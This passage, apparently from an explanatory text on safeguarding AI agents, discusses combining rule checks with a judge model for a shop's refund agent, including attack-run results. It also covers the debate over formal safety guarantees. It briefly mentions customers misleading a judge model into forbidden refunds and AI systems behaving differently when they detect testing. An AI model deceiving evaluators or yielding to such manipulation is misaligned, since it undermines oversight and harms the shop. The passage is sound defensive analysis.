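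A company can also combine explicit rules with a model-based check. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested this with its own check and with a call to a separate language model. Neither combination allowed a violation in 48 attack runs, though the true violation rate could still be as high as 7.4%. With the separate model, the agent completed 57 of 64 ordinary tasks, and review took 4.8 seconds per task. With Jev-Guard's own check, it completed 51, and review took 1.3 seconds. The comparison didn't include rules alone, so it doesn't show how much either check added.

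The conditional guarantee still holds if the judge can only deny calls that the rules allow, because every executed action then complies with the rules. If the judge can also overrule a denial, a customer who misleads the judge can get a forbidden refund. Giving the judge a veto means that more legitimate refunds are wrongly blocked. If the rules wrongly block 2% of legitimate refunds and the judge wrongly blocks 3%, the combination blocks between 3% and 5%, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

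*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks in ordinary code help only under three conditions: the system's records are enough to tell whether an action breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise carry out the forbidden action, and the agent's tasks put pressure on it to break the rule. The shop's refund limits meet the first two conditions, and customers who want more money will create the pressure. The shop should therefore enforce its limits with formal rules and add a judge model only to catch refunds that nobody asked for. It should send the refunds that the judge rejects to staff, since customers can't easily contest a model's mistake.

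### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want formal guarantees not only for refunds but also for AI systems that could do serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for such systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

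Advocates of formal proof argue mainly that tests cover too little. A capable AI system will meet situations that nobody tested, and it may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. A proof covers every situation in the model, and a regulator can check the proof without trusting the company that wrote it.

Critics reply that the world model is the weak point. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof can show that a program agrees with a model, but not that the model agrees with the world. He recalls that in 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because nobody had thought to include the moon in the specification.

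*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the most serious dangers from AI, such as those involving biology, are too complex to model in enough detail for a proof. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the situation, and people would have to keep inspecting the physical system to confirm that it still matched the model. The essay argues that more capable AI is unlikely to solve this, because better reasoning cannot replace missing data.

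Supporters can reasonably reply that a model can be useful without being complete if it errs on the safe side, as Tether does when it tracks data between files. They can add that a second program can watch for signs that the world no longer matches the model and switch the system to a safer mode. They can also point out that testing relies on assumptions that people rarely write down, mainly that future cases will resemble the test cases.

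Both replies have drawbacks. A cautious model blocks useful work, and it blocks more when the people writing it know less. LeanGuard, for instance, had to block calls to general-purpose tools such as a command line because it could not model their effects. A safer mode may also not exist. Under R3, doing nothing leaves a customer without the refund that the shop owes.

The critics are right about open-ended goals, but their argument is weak when applied to a refund limit. R1 depends on an amount, an order's refund total and an identity check. The shop records all three, and its staff can compare them with bank statements and customers' complaints. But proving that the agent obeys a rule never to give dangerous advice about a faulty charger would require a model of chargers, houses and what people do after reading a message. Nobody has such a model, so the shop should have the agent pass questions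 about faulty chargers to its staff.
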